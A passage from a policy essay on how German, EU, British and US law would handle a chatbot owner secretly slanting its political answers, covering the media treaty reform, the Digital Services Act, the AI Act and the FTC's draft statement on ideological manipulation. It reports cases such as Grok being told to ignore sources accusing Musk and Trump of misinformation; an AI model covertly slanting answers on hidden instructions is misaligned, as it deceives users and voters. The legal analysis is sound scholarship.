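The plausibility check is the most ambitious of these. It might catch an invented quotation, but it would pass an accurate answer that leaves out a scandal. Somebody would also have to decide which sources are reliable, which brings back the objection that a regulator would become an editor. In another item, the officials went further and suggested minimum journalistic standards for generative AI services whose output amounts to their own content, but they didn't specify the standards.

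The officials also considered strengthening the intermediary rules by expressly banning intermediaries from favouring their own content and making them disclose more about what they charge. They wanted AI developers to reveal in detail which works they had trained on.

The officials wanted concentration rules to extend well beyond television and cover companies that finance or distribute media. They proposed thresholds based on advertising and sales revenue, combined with other indicators such as reach or use, so that the test would measure power over public opinion as well as economic power. A company above the thresholds would face a closer examination, which would consider, among other things, whether it owned both content and the infrastructure that distributes it. Google and Meta fit that description, as does Musk's combination of Grok and X.

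### Whose words a chatbot's answers are

The states' officials left open how far an AI answer is the provider's own content. The media authorities put the question to two law professors, Jan Oster and Christoph Busch, as a follow-up to Lewandowski's study of AI search. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, Oster and Busch (2026) conclude that AI answers are normally the provider's own content.

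Their argument is easiest to follow when a chatbot invents a claim, because there is no outside author to whom a court could attribute it. They also apply it to accurate summaries. If a chatbot reduces a scholarly article to bullet points, the resulting text isn't in the original, and the scholar might reject it. They exempt passages that users can clearly recognise as somebody else's, such as marked quotations.

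German courts have mostly reasoned the same way. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google's autocomplete suggestions were the company's own content, because its program made the connections between the words. In May 2026 a Munich court held that Google's AI Overviews were the company's own statements. A court in Kiel had earlier rejected a company's defence that it took no part in an automated process, because the company had deliberately chosen to use AI to answer its users.

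A company that provides its own content is liable for it under general law, so a politician could sue over a chatbot's false answer. Oster and Busch say the protection EU law gives to services carrying their users' content doesn't fit, because no user supplied the answer. But they think the EU's Court of Justice could treat chatbots more leniently, as the court treated Google in the autocomplete case. Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance and had to act only once it knew of a violation.

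Unlike a chatbot's answer, the links beside it lead to other people's content, so Oster and Busch think the intermediary rules on transparency and discrimination generally apply to those links. Under present law, a media authority could therefore act against a company that systematically hid links to a newspaper, but it would have no rule requiring the answer itself to be balanced.

Oster and Busch recommend that the states create a separate category for AI search engines, a term they use to include chatbots that search the web. Services in this category would have seven duties meant to protect plurality. The last column of the table shows how each duty would apply to an owner who orders a political slant.

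| Proposed duty | Likely effect on an owner's slant |
|---|---|
| Responsibility for its own content | Covers false or defamatory claims, but not a one-sided choice of true ones |
| Naming and linking sources | Lets readers and researchers see a narrow choice of sources |
| Disclosing how it selects and ranks | Makes a secret rule against an outlet contradict a public statement |
| No discrimination against journalistic outlets | Protects a critical newspaper, but not a rival party |
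| Making especially trustworthy outlets easy to find | Puts another account within the user's reach |
| Transparency about targeting | Could reveal that different voters get different answers |
| An agent in Germany who accepts legal documents | Makes complaints and lawsuits practical |

The seven duties mainly concern sources, which are easier to check than tone. They don't require balanced answers or forbid the owner from giving orders, so a company could obey all seven and still tell its chatbot to describe one party's policies more warmly.

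The opinion also sets out how a German court might weigh a challenge. AI systems have no fundamental rights of their own, but the companies that run them have the freedom to do business and, in principle, freedom of communication. Oster and Busch expect an answer to get more protection the more it reflects a human decision. An owner's deliberate order would then get more protection than an accidental lean, an awkward result that Tim Wu's exception also produced for search engines. But Oster and Busch also list improper influence on elections and one-sided power over public opinion among the dangers that can justify a restriction. A deliberate order before an election would therefore strengthen both the owner's claim to protection and the case for a restriction.

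### Where the German reform stands

The states have split the reform in two. Schleswig-Holstein's government told its parliament that the state premiers approved the draft of the first part on 25 June 2026. According to a document from Berlin's state parliament, this part mainly settles which authority supervises existing duties under EU law, including those in the Media Freedom Act and the AI Act. It also gives the media authorities a legal basis for using their own AI tool, KIVI.

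The second part contains the new rules for AI. Deutschlandfunk's *Einigung auf neuen Staatsvertrag für die digitale Medienwelt* (2026) reported that the Broadcasting Commission adopted a draft in September 2026. taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported the same day that the states wanted to regulate providers of AI-based information systems. The draft was still out for consultation in November. On 20 November Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, said that adapting the treaty to the digital media world was overdue. The premiers still have to agree on a final text and the parliaments have to ratify it, so chatbot companies have no duties under it yet.

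The consultation draft would replace the television test with one for the whole "opinion market", covering television, radio, the press, online media, platforms and AI providers. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), an article in a trade union magazine, a new advisory council would calculate each company's advertising and sales revenue in Germany. If the total exceeded a provisional €4 billion, the law would presume that the company had dominant opinion power. The company could try to rebut the presumption before the media authorities.

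Companies could reduce the total by contributing to diversity. Carrying a regional or independent programme on television would halve the revenue that counts, so a broadcaster with €6 billion would count as having €3 billion and avoid the presumption. A chatbot company has no television channel, so it could not get this discount, but it might qualify for others, such as the one for making public-interest journalism easy to find.

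The draft puts much more weight on revenue than the officials' 2025 paper did, so it has the weakness of any revenue cap on chatbot owners. Search advertising could put Google over the €4 billion threshold, while Grok would probably stay far below it however slanted its answers were. The draft also refers to revenue from journalistic services, and if only that revenue counted, hardly any AI company would reach the threshold. A company that exceeded it would surely cite the EU Court of Justice's 2020 ruling against Italy's revenue limits.

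Georgios Gounalakis, the KEK's chairman, makes a related criticism. He told Menschen Machen Medien that revenue alone can't establish opinion power and that the test should also consider factors such as the technology of distribution. He added that the Federal Constitutional Court requires the states to prevent dominance before it arises, but the draft provides no way to stop a dangerous development early. Gounalakis has an institutional interest in the dispute, since his commission would lose its power to decide and half of the new council's members would come from the media authorities. But his criticism is sound, because a chatbot could gain a large audience for news years before it earned much from it.

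Other parts of the draft deal with social media feeds. Platforms would have to allow links to journalism free of charge and could not demote posts that contain them. At least one in five recommendations would have to lead to an outlet with "public value" status, though users could switch this off. The status depends on measurable criteria such as spending on news, regional coverage and editorial staff. The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn told Menschen Machen Medien (*Neue Regeln für große Plattformen*, 2026) that these criteria involve no political judgment, so a right-wing outlet could qualify. A legislator could apply a similar quota to the links beneath a chatbot's answer, though not to the answer itself, which isn't a list of recommendations. Users could then use the links to check the answer, without an official having to grade it.

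German officials also disagree about who should supervise AI. Courts have long required media supervision to be independent of the government, to keep ministers from influencing coverage of themselves. When the federal government drafted its law to enforce the AI Act, the office of Rhineland-Palatinate's premier objected that the wording could move media supervision to the Federal Network Agency, which has to follow ministers' instructions. This objection matters more for chatbots than for most AI products because people ask chatbots about the government.

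### The Media Freedom Act and the meaning of "media service"

Most of the European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. It requires news outlets to name their influential shareholders and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately profit from or control the outlet), publish what they earn from state advertising, protect editors from interference, and disclose conflicts of interest that might affect the news. An owner's launch contracts with a government could be such a conflict.

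Whether chatbot companies have these duties depends on the definition of a media service. The service's principal purpose, or that of a separable part of it, must be to provide programmes or press publications to the public under a provider's editorial responsibility. Editorial responsibility means effective control over which items appear and how the provider organises them.

An owner who decides which sources a chatbot trusts has a form of editorial control, and if German courts are right that the answers are the company's own, the company can't describe itself as a mere carrier. But a chatbot's main purpose isn't to provide journalism, and an answer written for one person isn't a programme or part of a press publication. The act's drafters also appear to have had human editors in mind. To claim special protection against removal by large platforms, an outlet must declare that it doesn't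 provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control, and a chatbot writes almost everything without either.

The better reading is that ChatGPT and Grok as a whole are not media services. A separate product could be one, such as a daily AI news bulletin that a company sends in the same form to all subscribers. The odd result is that a small local news site covering an election has to name its owners, while an assistant that answers questions about that election for millions of people does not.

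The act's merger rules are broader. Each member state must assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism and editorial independence, separately from the competition review. The authority making the assessment must consider the effect on public opinion, the online environment, the parties' other businesses, the safeguards for editors, and whether the outlets would survive without the deal. A board of national media regulators can give an opinion when a merger affects the wider European market.

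These rules apply if at least one party is a media service or an online platform that gives access to media content, so a chatbot company that bought a newspaper would face a review. A merger of two chatbot-only companies probably would not, although it might reduce the number of voices more than the newspaper purchase would. The rules also require a change of control, so they would not have covered xAI's merger with X.

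### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties begin four months after the European Commission designates a service. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. In June 2026, however, Oster and Busch could cite only press reports that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

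The Digital Services Act is hard to apply to chatbots partly because EU lawmakers adopted it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act regulates intermediaries, which carry or store information that users provide. Lawmakers added search engines late in the negotiations and never fully fitted them into that scheme. The act defines a search engine as a service that searches the web and shows results in any format, which could include a chatbot with web access but not the original ChatGPT, which had none.

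Oster and Busch see a conflict between designating ChatGPT under this act and their main conclusion. If the answers are the company's own content, the company isn't acting as an intermediary when it writes them, so a decision to designate ChatGPT could be challenged. The legal reasoning that makes a company liable for its answers therefore weakens the case for auditing them under the act. Oster and Busch also find good arguments for designation. The act is meant to be technology-neutral, and two related EU laws define a search engine without requiring it to be an intermediary. They want lawmakers to settle the question.

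The act already covers some AI answers because they are part of a designated service. Google Search is designated, and Oster and Busch think that adding AI Overviews and an AI mode didn't change its status. X is also designated, so its risk assessments have to cover Grok's replies on the network. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation, mainly because of sexualised images, into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. X's designation doesn't automatically cover the separate Grok app.

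A designated company must assess at least once a year whether its service creates systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism, civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It pays an independent auditor to check each year whether it has met its obligations. It must give approved researchers access to data, and it publishes the assessment and audit, from which it may remove confidential material.

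Unlike the researchers who tested chatbots for slant, the auditor judges whether the company identified and managed its risks. The act sets no limit on how slanted answers may be. The company also writes the risk assessment, and an owner who secretly ordered a slant would be unlikely to let staff list the order as a risk.

The Commission's powers of investigation are more useful against such an owner. It can demand documents, question employees, inspect offices, and require a company to explain its algorithms and give access to them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could use these powers to obtain a system prompt and its history, but only if it already had a reason to be suspicious.

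### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act covers chatbots as products, whether or not they count as media or intermediaries. Providers must ensure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated output so that machines can detect it. The experiments on labels suggest that telling people they are dealing with AI does little to protect them from slant.

Another rule covers AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Whoever uses AI to produce such text must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Oster and Busch consider this rule badly drafted and want guidance on how it applies to AI search. It isn't clear, for instance, whether an answer that only one person sees counts as published. Even on the broadest reading, the rule wouldn't require telling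 users anything about the chatbot's owner.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content using an official template. They must list the largest sources of scraped web text, so a researcher might notice that a major newspaper was missing. The summary doesn't include the guidelines given to raters, the system prompt or the sites a chatbot searches when it answers, which are what an owner would use to change answers quickly.

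Two stronger parts of the act look relevant but would be hard to use. Systems intended to influence elections or voting count as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. But a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and an owner who secretly planned to influence a vote would not disclose that there. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027.

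The act bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, distort their behaviour as a result, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle to show significant harm from an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured for covert slant, even if it were enough to decide a close election.

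Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation of large populations among them. Companies that follow the code report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The code could lead a company to test how persuasive its model is, but neither it nor the AI Act requires the company to reveal who can change the model's political instructions.

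### Britain's merger test

The culture secretary can invoke the public-interest test on several grounds under the Enterprise Act 2002. For newspapers, these are accurate news, free expression of opinion and a sufficient plurality of views. For mergers that involve broadcasters, they include whether enough different people control the media that serve an audience. Ofcom reports on these grounds and the Competition and Markets Authority reports on competition. The culture secretary decides whether to order a longer investigation and, after it, whether to block the deal or attach conditions.

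*The future of news*, a 2024 House of Lords committee report, found that Ofcom's rules were poorly suited to the current news market. Ofcom had already warned in 2021 and 2022 that search engines and social networks had great influence over which news people saw, that the plurality rules didn't cover this, and that new powers over transparency and user choice might be needed.

In 2025 Parliament extended the merger test from printed newspapers to online news publications and news magazines, so a chatbot company that bought a British news website could now face a review. Parliament did not adopt the committee's view that the test should also cover technology firms that summarise the news.

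The 2025 changes also let foreign state investors hold up to 15% of a British newspaper, as an exception to a 2024 ban. No equivalent media rule limits their stakes in a chatbot company, though ministers can review large investments in AI on national security grounds. British law also bars political parties from holding broadcasting licences, but it doesn't stop them from owning a chatbot.

The Competition and Markets Authority has moved faster than the media regulator, using new powers over dominant technology firms. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI answers while still appearing in ordinary search results. This could help newspapers bargain for payment, and so protect some of the reporting that chatbots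 rely on, but it would not affect what an owner tells the chatbot to say.

### One order in three systems

Suppose that two weeks before a national election, the owner of a popular chatbot has an employee add two sentences to its system prompt, instructing it to present party A favourably and to stop citing a newspaper that has criticised the party. Nobody pays for this, and the chatbot's answers contain no false statements.

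| System | Closest rule | Who enforces it | What the public would probably learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ban on discriminating against journalistic outlets, for the second sentence only | A state media authority, usually after the newspaper complains | That the newspaper lost its links, if it noticed |
| EU | Duty to assess and reduce risks to elections, if the Commission has designated the service | The European Commission | An edited risk report, months after the vote |
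| Britain | None in media law | Nobody | Nothing, unless an employee or journalist revealed it |

German law treats the two sentences differently. The first concerns the company's own words, but the treaty's duties of balance apply to broadcasters. The second affects someone else's journalism, so the newspaper could argue that the company had departed from its published criteria. The newspaper would first have to notice a fall in visitors from the chatbot and work out the cause, which might take longer than the campaign. The company could reply that it isn't an intermediary or that Ireland, as its home country, is responsible for regulating it.

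If the states adopt the consultation draft, the order would not trigger its concentration test, which depends on revenue. Oster and Busch's proposed category would require every answer to name its sources, which would make the missing newspaper easier to spot. It would also require the company to publish its selection criteria, which the hidden rule would contradict. The favourable treatment of party A would remain legal.

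The EU's annual cycle is too slow for a two-week campaign. The company might have finished its last risk assessment months earlier, and it has up to three months after receiving an audit to publish the results. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but it would need evidence while the sentences were still in use. The Commission could not use these powers if it had not designated the chatbot. The Media Freedom Act's protection for editors would not help either, since the chatbot probably isn't a media service and the employee isn't an editor.

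In Britain, Ofcom could act if a licensed television channel did the same thing, because news programmes have to be duly impartial. Election law would do little to restrain a chatbot company. A company has to register as a campaigner only once it spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning across the country, and adding a sentence to a prompt costs almost nothing. If the company had advertised its chatbot as politically neutral, the Competition and Markets Authority might treat the advertisement as misleading under consumer law and could fine the company, most likely long after the election.

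Stronger rules would apply in two other cases. If party A had paid for the favourable answers, EU rules on political advertising would require a label naming the sponsor, and British law would require paid online election material to name the people behind it. If the chatbot had made false claims about a candidate, the candidate could sue, and in Germany the company could not easily argue that the chatbot's words were not its own. Neither case covers an owner who favours a party out of conviction and has the chatbot make only true statements.

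## American efforts to police bias in chatbots

American media law would not cover the owner's two-sentence order either, but consumer law might. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, published a draft policy statement on chatbots. Under the draft, a company may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers a chatbot's answers towards an ideological aim.

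### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it meets three conditions: the company says, omits or does something likely to mislead, the customer is acting reasonably, and the matter is important enough to affect the customer's decisions.

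The FTC starts from AI companies' advertising, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes that the companies have promised, openly or by implication, to aim for the best output their technology and resources allow. It then argues that users rely on this promise, because they accept more than 90% of answers without checking them, and that they don't expect the company to have a hidden aim that competes with the users' aims.

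A company breaks the promise, whatever its motive, if it trains or configures a model to put an undisclosed ideological aim ahead of what the user asked for. The FTC exempts "hallucinations", false statements caused by a model's technical limits, because nobody designed them. It also exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and restrictions meant to prevent cyberattacks.

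A company can avoid liability by telling users clearly and conspicuously what it is doing. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the chatbot departs from what users would expect, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains. An openly partisan chatbot would therefore be legal, as it would be under Grimmelmann's adviser theory.

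The White House wanted the statement mainly for use against state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In its draft statement, the FTC names Colorado, which had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado's legislature replaced that law in May 2026 with one that focuses on disclosure and consumer rights, but the FTC says the new law raises many of the same concerns. It argues that companies might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for uneven results between groups, and that obeying a state law would not excuse them.

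The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open to public comment until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal on 31 August, and it is unclear whether the agency has adopted it since. The statement sets out how the FTC interprets existing law and creates no new duties. A policy statement normally carries less legal force than any other guidance an agency issues, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

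### Whether it would reach an owner's own slant

As worded, the draft covers owners. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes a passage from it warning that companies may be tempted to change their systems secretly "to further their own or their employees' political agendas". The February 2025 instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation would fit that description well if xAI was already advertising Grok as truth-seeking.

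The table applies the FTC's reasoning to several kinds of slant.

| Case | Would the theory cover it? |
|---|---|
| Secret instruction to hide criticism of the owner | Yes, if the company advertises accuracy or truth-seeking |
| Secret political order at a company that promised never to give one | Yes, and the promise would be easy to prove |
| Political instruction published on a site for programmers but not in the app | Probably, because few users would see it |
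| Lean that emerged from training without anyone intending it | Probably not, because nobody designed it |
| Openly partisan chatbot | No, if the notice is prominent |

The second case matters because OpenAI has made such a promise, saying it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That promise is specific, and the FTC could test it against the company's records without deciding whether ChatGPT had described a political party fairly. xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" is much vaguer, and its lawyers would argue that it is advertising nobody takes literally.

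The FTC could also get the evidence that outside auditors lack. It can order companies to hand over internal information even when it hasn't accused them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies with consumer chatbots, in an inquiry about children's safety. It could use a similar order to make companies disclose who wrote each political instruction in a system prompt, and when.

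However, the draft does not make clear when steering becomes illegal. In a footnote, the FTC admits that the line "may be difficult to draw" and gives only one clear example, a system forced to put a single ideological aim above everything else. That example is far more extreme than an owner adding one sentence about one newspaper.

The examples also point in one political direction. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, says they include "equity", the correction of "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology". Sayyed adds that the main evidence for secret distortion is a single news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The Grok incidents would have been much better evidence.

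### Support for the draft

Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, supports the draft more than most of the critics do. He agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a company has designed it to pursue aims they wouldn't expect, that motive is irrelevant, and that fine print can't correct a misleading impression. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, also accepts that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue, though it thinks the FTC has overlooked an important part of the problem.

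Sayyed disputes the draft's proof. FTC rules require evidence, such as surveys, that customers read an implied promise into an advertisement, unless the promise is clear from the advertisement itself. The draft instead relies on different companies' slogans to attribute one promise to the whole industry. It also acknowledges that AI systems usually pursue several aims and that users often expect this, so the FTC would have to show which hidden aims surprise them.

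The 90% figure doesn't show that users believe the chatbot has no political lean. It comes from a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that users checked facts and claims that mattered in 8.7% of cases. People may skip the check because they are busy or because little depends on the answer.

### The "Fair and Balanced" objection

In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for advertising itself as "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the FTC's Republican chairman, declined, saying there was no way to evaluate the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". Szóka, Jung and Boulton, of the think tank TechFreedom, argue that the new draft fails for the same reason. They say officials could not decide whether Claude is "accurate" without deciding which theories are correct and which sources are reputable.

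Encyclopedias are another precedent. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised readers impartiality, without any political or religious bias, a stronger promise than any AI company has made. The FTC has repeatedly taken encyclopedia publishers to court over their sales methods, but Szóka and colleagues say the agency has never policed the objectivity of their articles.

The FTC's best answer is that its theory concerns what companies say about their chatbots, not what the chatbots tell users. Moriarty (2026), though a critic of the draft, reads it this way in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. A company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes, provided it doesn't claim or imply the opposite. Muris would have had to watch and judge Fox's programmes, but if an AI company promises not to give its chatbot hidden political instructions, an investigator only has to look for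 the instructions.

A case that Szóka and colleagues use against the FTC helps it here. The agency sued Agora Financial, which published a book about diabetes. The court declined to judge most of the book's medical claims, but it found two of the advertisements' claims actionable. One said the programme had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of it was about diet. The judge could see that by comparing the advertisement with the book, much as an investigator could compare an AI company's promise with its system prompt.

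This answer works for specific promises but not for the promise of accuracy that the FTC finds in every advertisement. To prove that a company broke the promise of accuracy, the agency would have to show that an answer about immigration or abortion was less than the best possible, and TechFreedom is right that the agency should not decide this. Moriarty adds that, in a case about tractors that could spray burning fuel, the FTC itself once refused to treat silence about a product's dangers as deception because the concept would then have almost no limits.

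Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that post-training always involves people choosing which answers to prefer, so there is no unaltered, accurate version of a chatbot that the FTC could tell a company to restore. The groups also object to the remedy because it would require a company to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which most companies would deny. The FTC could reply that companies are free to describe their aims in their own words, but the agency would decide afterwards whether those words were prominent and frank enough, so a cautious company would probably use the FTC's wording.

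### The civil rights objection

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, warns that the FTC's draft would discourage companies from obeying civil rights law. If a landlord's screening software approved white applicants and rejected black applicants with similar records, a developer who corrected the fault could worry that the FTC would call the correction a hidden pursuit of "equity". The signatories say the FTC cites no customer deceived by such a correction, and add that biased training data is itself a source of wrong answers. The National Consumer Law Center makes much the same complaint in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

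The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) separates two uses of AI that the draft treats alike. The ACLU argues that a company's choices about the tone, content and sources of a chatbot's answers resemble an editor's, and that the First Amendment protects them. It considers the use of software to choose tenants or job applicants a business decision, in which the state may forbid discrimination. The ACLU also doubts that anyone would feel deceived to learn that a product obeys the law.

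The FTC could reply that it doesn't forbid anyone to correct for bias, and that a developer can comply with both the state and the FTC by disclosing the correction. This argument has some force when a chatbot answers factual questions. A user who asks about the causes of a pay gap might reasonably want to know that the developer had told the model to favour one explanation, even if the purpose was admirable.

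The reply is much weaker for hiring and lending software. Rejected applicants never saw the advertisements, and warning a landlord that the product "prioritises equity" would suggest that lawful software is defective. Sayyed thinks disclosure also undermines the FTC's case against Colorado, because the two laws don't conflict if a company can satisfy both by disclosing what it does. If the FTC dropped discrimination law from the statement and covered only hidden instructions in products that answer the public's questions, it would lose little that matters to this question.

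### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The federal government has gone further as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example through its system prompt.

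In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, which is a short technical description of a model. In June 2026 the government proposed a purchasing regulation that would make the principles binding on contractors. Under the proposed text, which Szóka and colleagues quote, a model must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The contractor may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output.

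That last duty would apply directly to an owner who ordered a slant in either direction. It is also on firmer legal ground than the FTC's draft. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories think the draft is unconstitutional, but they accept that the government may well be allowed to set such terms for what it buys. However, the terms protect only officials, because a company could sell the government a neutral version and keep a slanted one for everyone else, much as xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the editorial instructions used on X.

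The order's first big test suggests that agencies won't apply it evenly. In August 2025 advocacy groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government, partly because of its antisemitic posts in July and its deference to Musk's views. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to federal departments for 42 cents each. A neutrality clause restrains an owner only if the customer wants to enforce it, and Musk's company was selling to an administration he had helped to elect.

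The contract terms could also support the FTC's theory. If a supplier promises the government that its model is neutral, the FTC might treat that promise as a claim to the public and sue if the model proves biased. Szóka and colleagues argue that the agency could not presume such a promise matters to consumers, because the company made it to win a contract, not to attract customers.

### Proposals for disclosure

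The December 2025 order also told the FCC to begin a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A rule that made every large company publish its system prompts would help users far more than anything a state now requires, but a weak rule could displace California's training-data law and put little in its place. The FCC's power to write either rule is doubtful, because Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, not over the companies that develop software.

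The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would encourage AI developers to disclose information about their models without requiring them to. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. This protection would appeal to companies worried about malpractice claims. It offers much less to an owner with political aims, who could choose not to take part, because a slanted answer about an election rarely leads to a lawsuit.

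Public Knowledge and its co-signatories suggest a more direct rule requiring companies to disclose the system prompts of their commercial chatbots. The text already exists, so a company wouldn't have to write anything new or take a position on whether it is biased. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. They would also accept mandatory model cards, but they think it is too early to require scores on standard tests, because many of them are poor measures of what they are meant to test. Audits of political slant support this concern, since their results disagree.

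Publishing the prompt would have revealed the February 2025 instruction on the day an employee added it, provided the published text matched the text in use. xAI's public copy has been incomplete and probably out of date. A disclosure law would therefore need to set a deadline for publishing each change and give someone the right to compare the public copy with the one in use.

### Whether these powers serve whoever governs

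Critics of the FTC's draft fear that officials would use it against chatbots that displease the president. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) makes the accusation in its title. Their fear has a precedent, because the FCC has been using old powers over broadcasters in much this way since January 2025, when Trump made Brendan Carr its chairman.

In his first days Carr revived complaints about how ABC, CBS and NBC had treated the 2024 presidential candidates. His Democratic predecessor had dismissed them a week earlier, together with a complaint against a Fox station, which Carr did not revive. The CBS complaint was about how *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris. Trump was suing CBS over the same interview, and many lawyers thought he would lose.

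CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's consent to sell itself to the film company Skydance. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit. About three weeks later the FCC voted two to one to approve the sale, after Skydance promised to ensure a range of viewpoints in CBS's programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at the network. Both companies denied that the settlement and the approval were connected. The FCC never ruled that CBS had distorted anything.

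In September 2025 Carr objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said that the FCC could "do this the easy way or the hard way". Within hours two large owners of ABC stations, Nexstar and Sinclair, said they would stop showing his programme, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar was then seeking permission to buy TEGNA. Critics, including some Republican senators, protested, and Kimmel was back on ABC in less than a week. Carr has continued to put pressure on ABC. In July 2026 Techdirt accused him in a headline of making "empty threats" against the network for not airing Trump's false claims of election fraud.

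Carr's defenders can point out that broadcasters accept public duties in return for free use of the airwaves, and that Democrats under Kennedy and Johnson also used complaints to silence opponents. Both points are true, but the second strengthens the objection because it shows that neither party can be trusted with a vague power over fairness. The rules themselves did less damage than the companies' need for approvals from the people applying them. The threat worked without any broadcaster losing its licence.

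Chatbot companies hold no broadcast licences, so the FCC's threats wouldn't carry over directly. But several of them sell to the government, and all may one day want permission for a merger, which the FTC often reviews. The FTC has also shown that it can aim an investigation at a critic. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked its demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported that ads on Musk's X appeared beside extremist posts. She found that the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting.

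The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has not been consistent about chatbots. He earlier opposed sending the Justice Department a complaint against Snap over its chatbot, saying that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. States later sued Snap for calling that chatbot safe for children when it had given sexual advice to a user posing as a 13-year-old. Moriarty finds it hard to reconcile Ferguson's earlier position with the current draft, though he admits that the federal complaint is secret and may have had other faults. The FTC has no minority commissioners left, so nobody inside the agency can say publicly whether the criticism is fair.

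A later administration would inherit any powers the current one creates. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories give the example of a future FTC declaring a chatbot's answers about climate science or vaccine safety a "suppression of accuracy". The legal argument would be the same, and Grok would be an obvious first target.

### Rules that would be harder to abuse

Sayyed proposes a neutral version of the FTC's principle. A hidden aim of any political leaning would be illegal only if the agency could prove that users expected something specific and that the difference mattered to them. He would also confine cases to facts that anyone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated rule, consulted the sources it named or avoided the data it was supposed to avoid. Under such a rule, the FTC could act against a company that promised to search all major newspapers and secretly excluded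 one, but not against a company whose summary of a debate struck officials as left-wing.

A neutrally worded law can still be enforced selectively, as the Fox complaint shows. The law could require the agency to examine every chatbot above a certain size at the same time, with the same questions, and publish its findings. An official who wanted to punish one company would then have to explain why a rival with the same fault had not been punished. Disclosure rules could also specify the wording, position and timing of each notice. The ACLU objects that the draft's open-ended standard leaves the FTC free to decide afterwards whether a company has disclosed enough, and a standard notice would remove most of that freedom.

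The enforcing body should have no say over mergers, licences or contracts, so that it can't use them to bargain with a company. It would have to persuade a court before it could fine anyone or order a change. State attorneys general could also bring cases. They are politicians, but they belong to both parties, so a company couldn't escape the law by pleasing one president.

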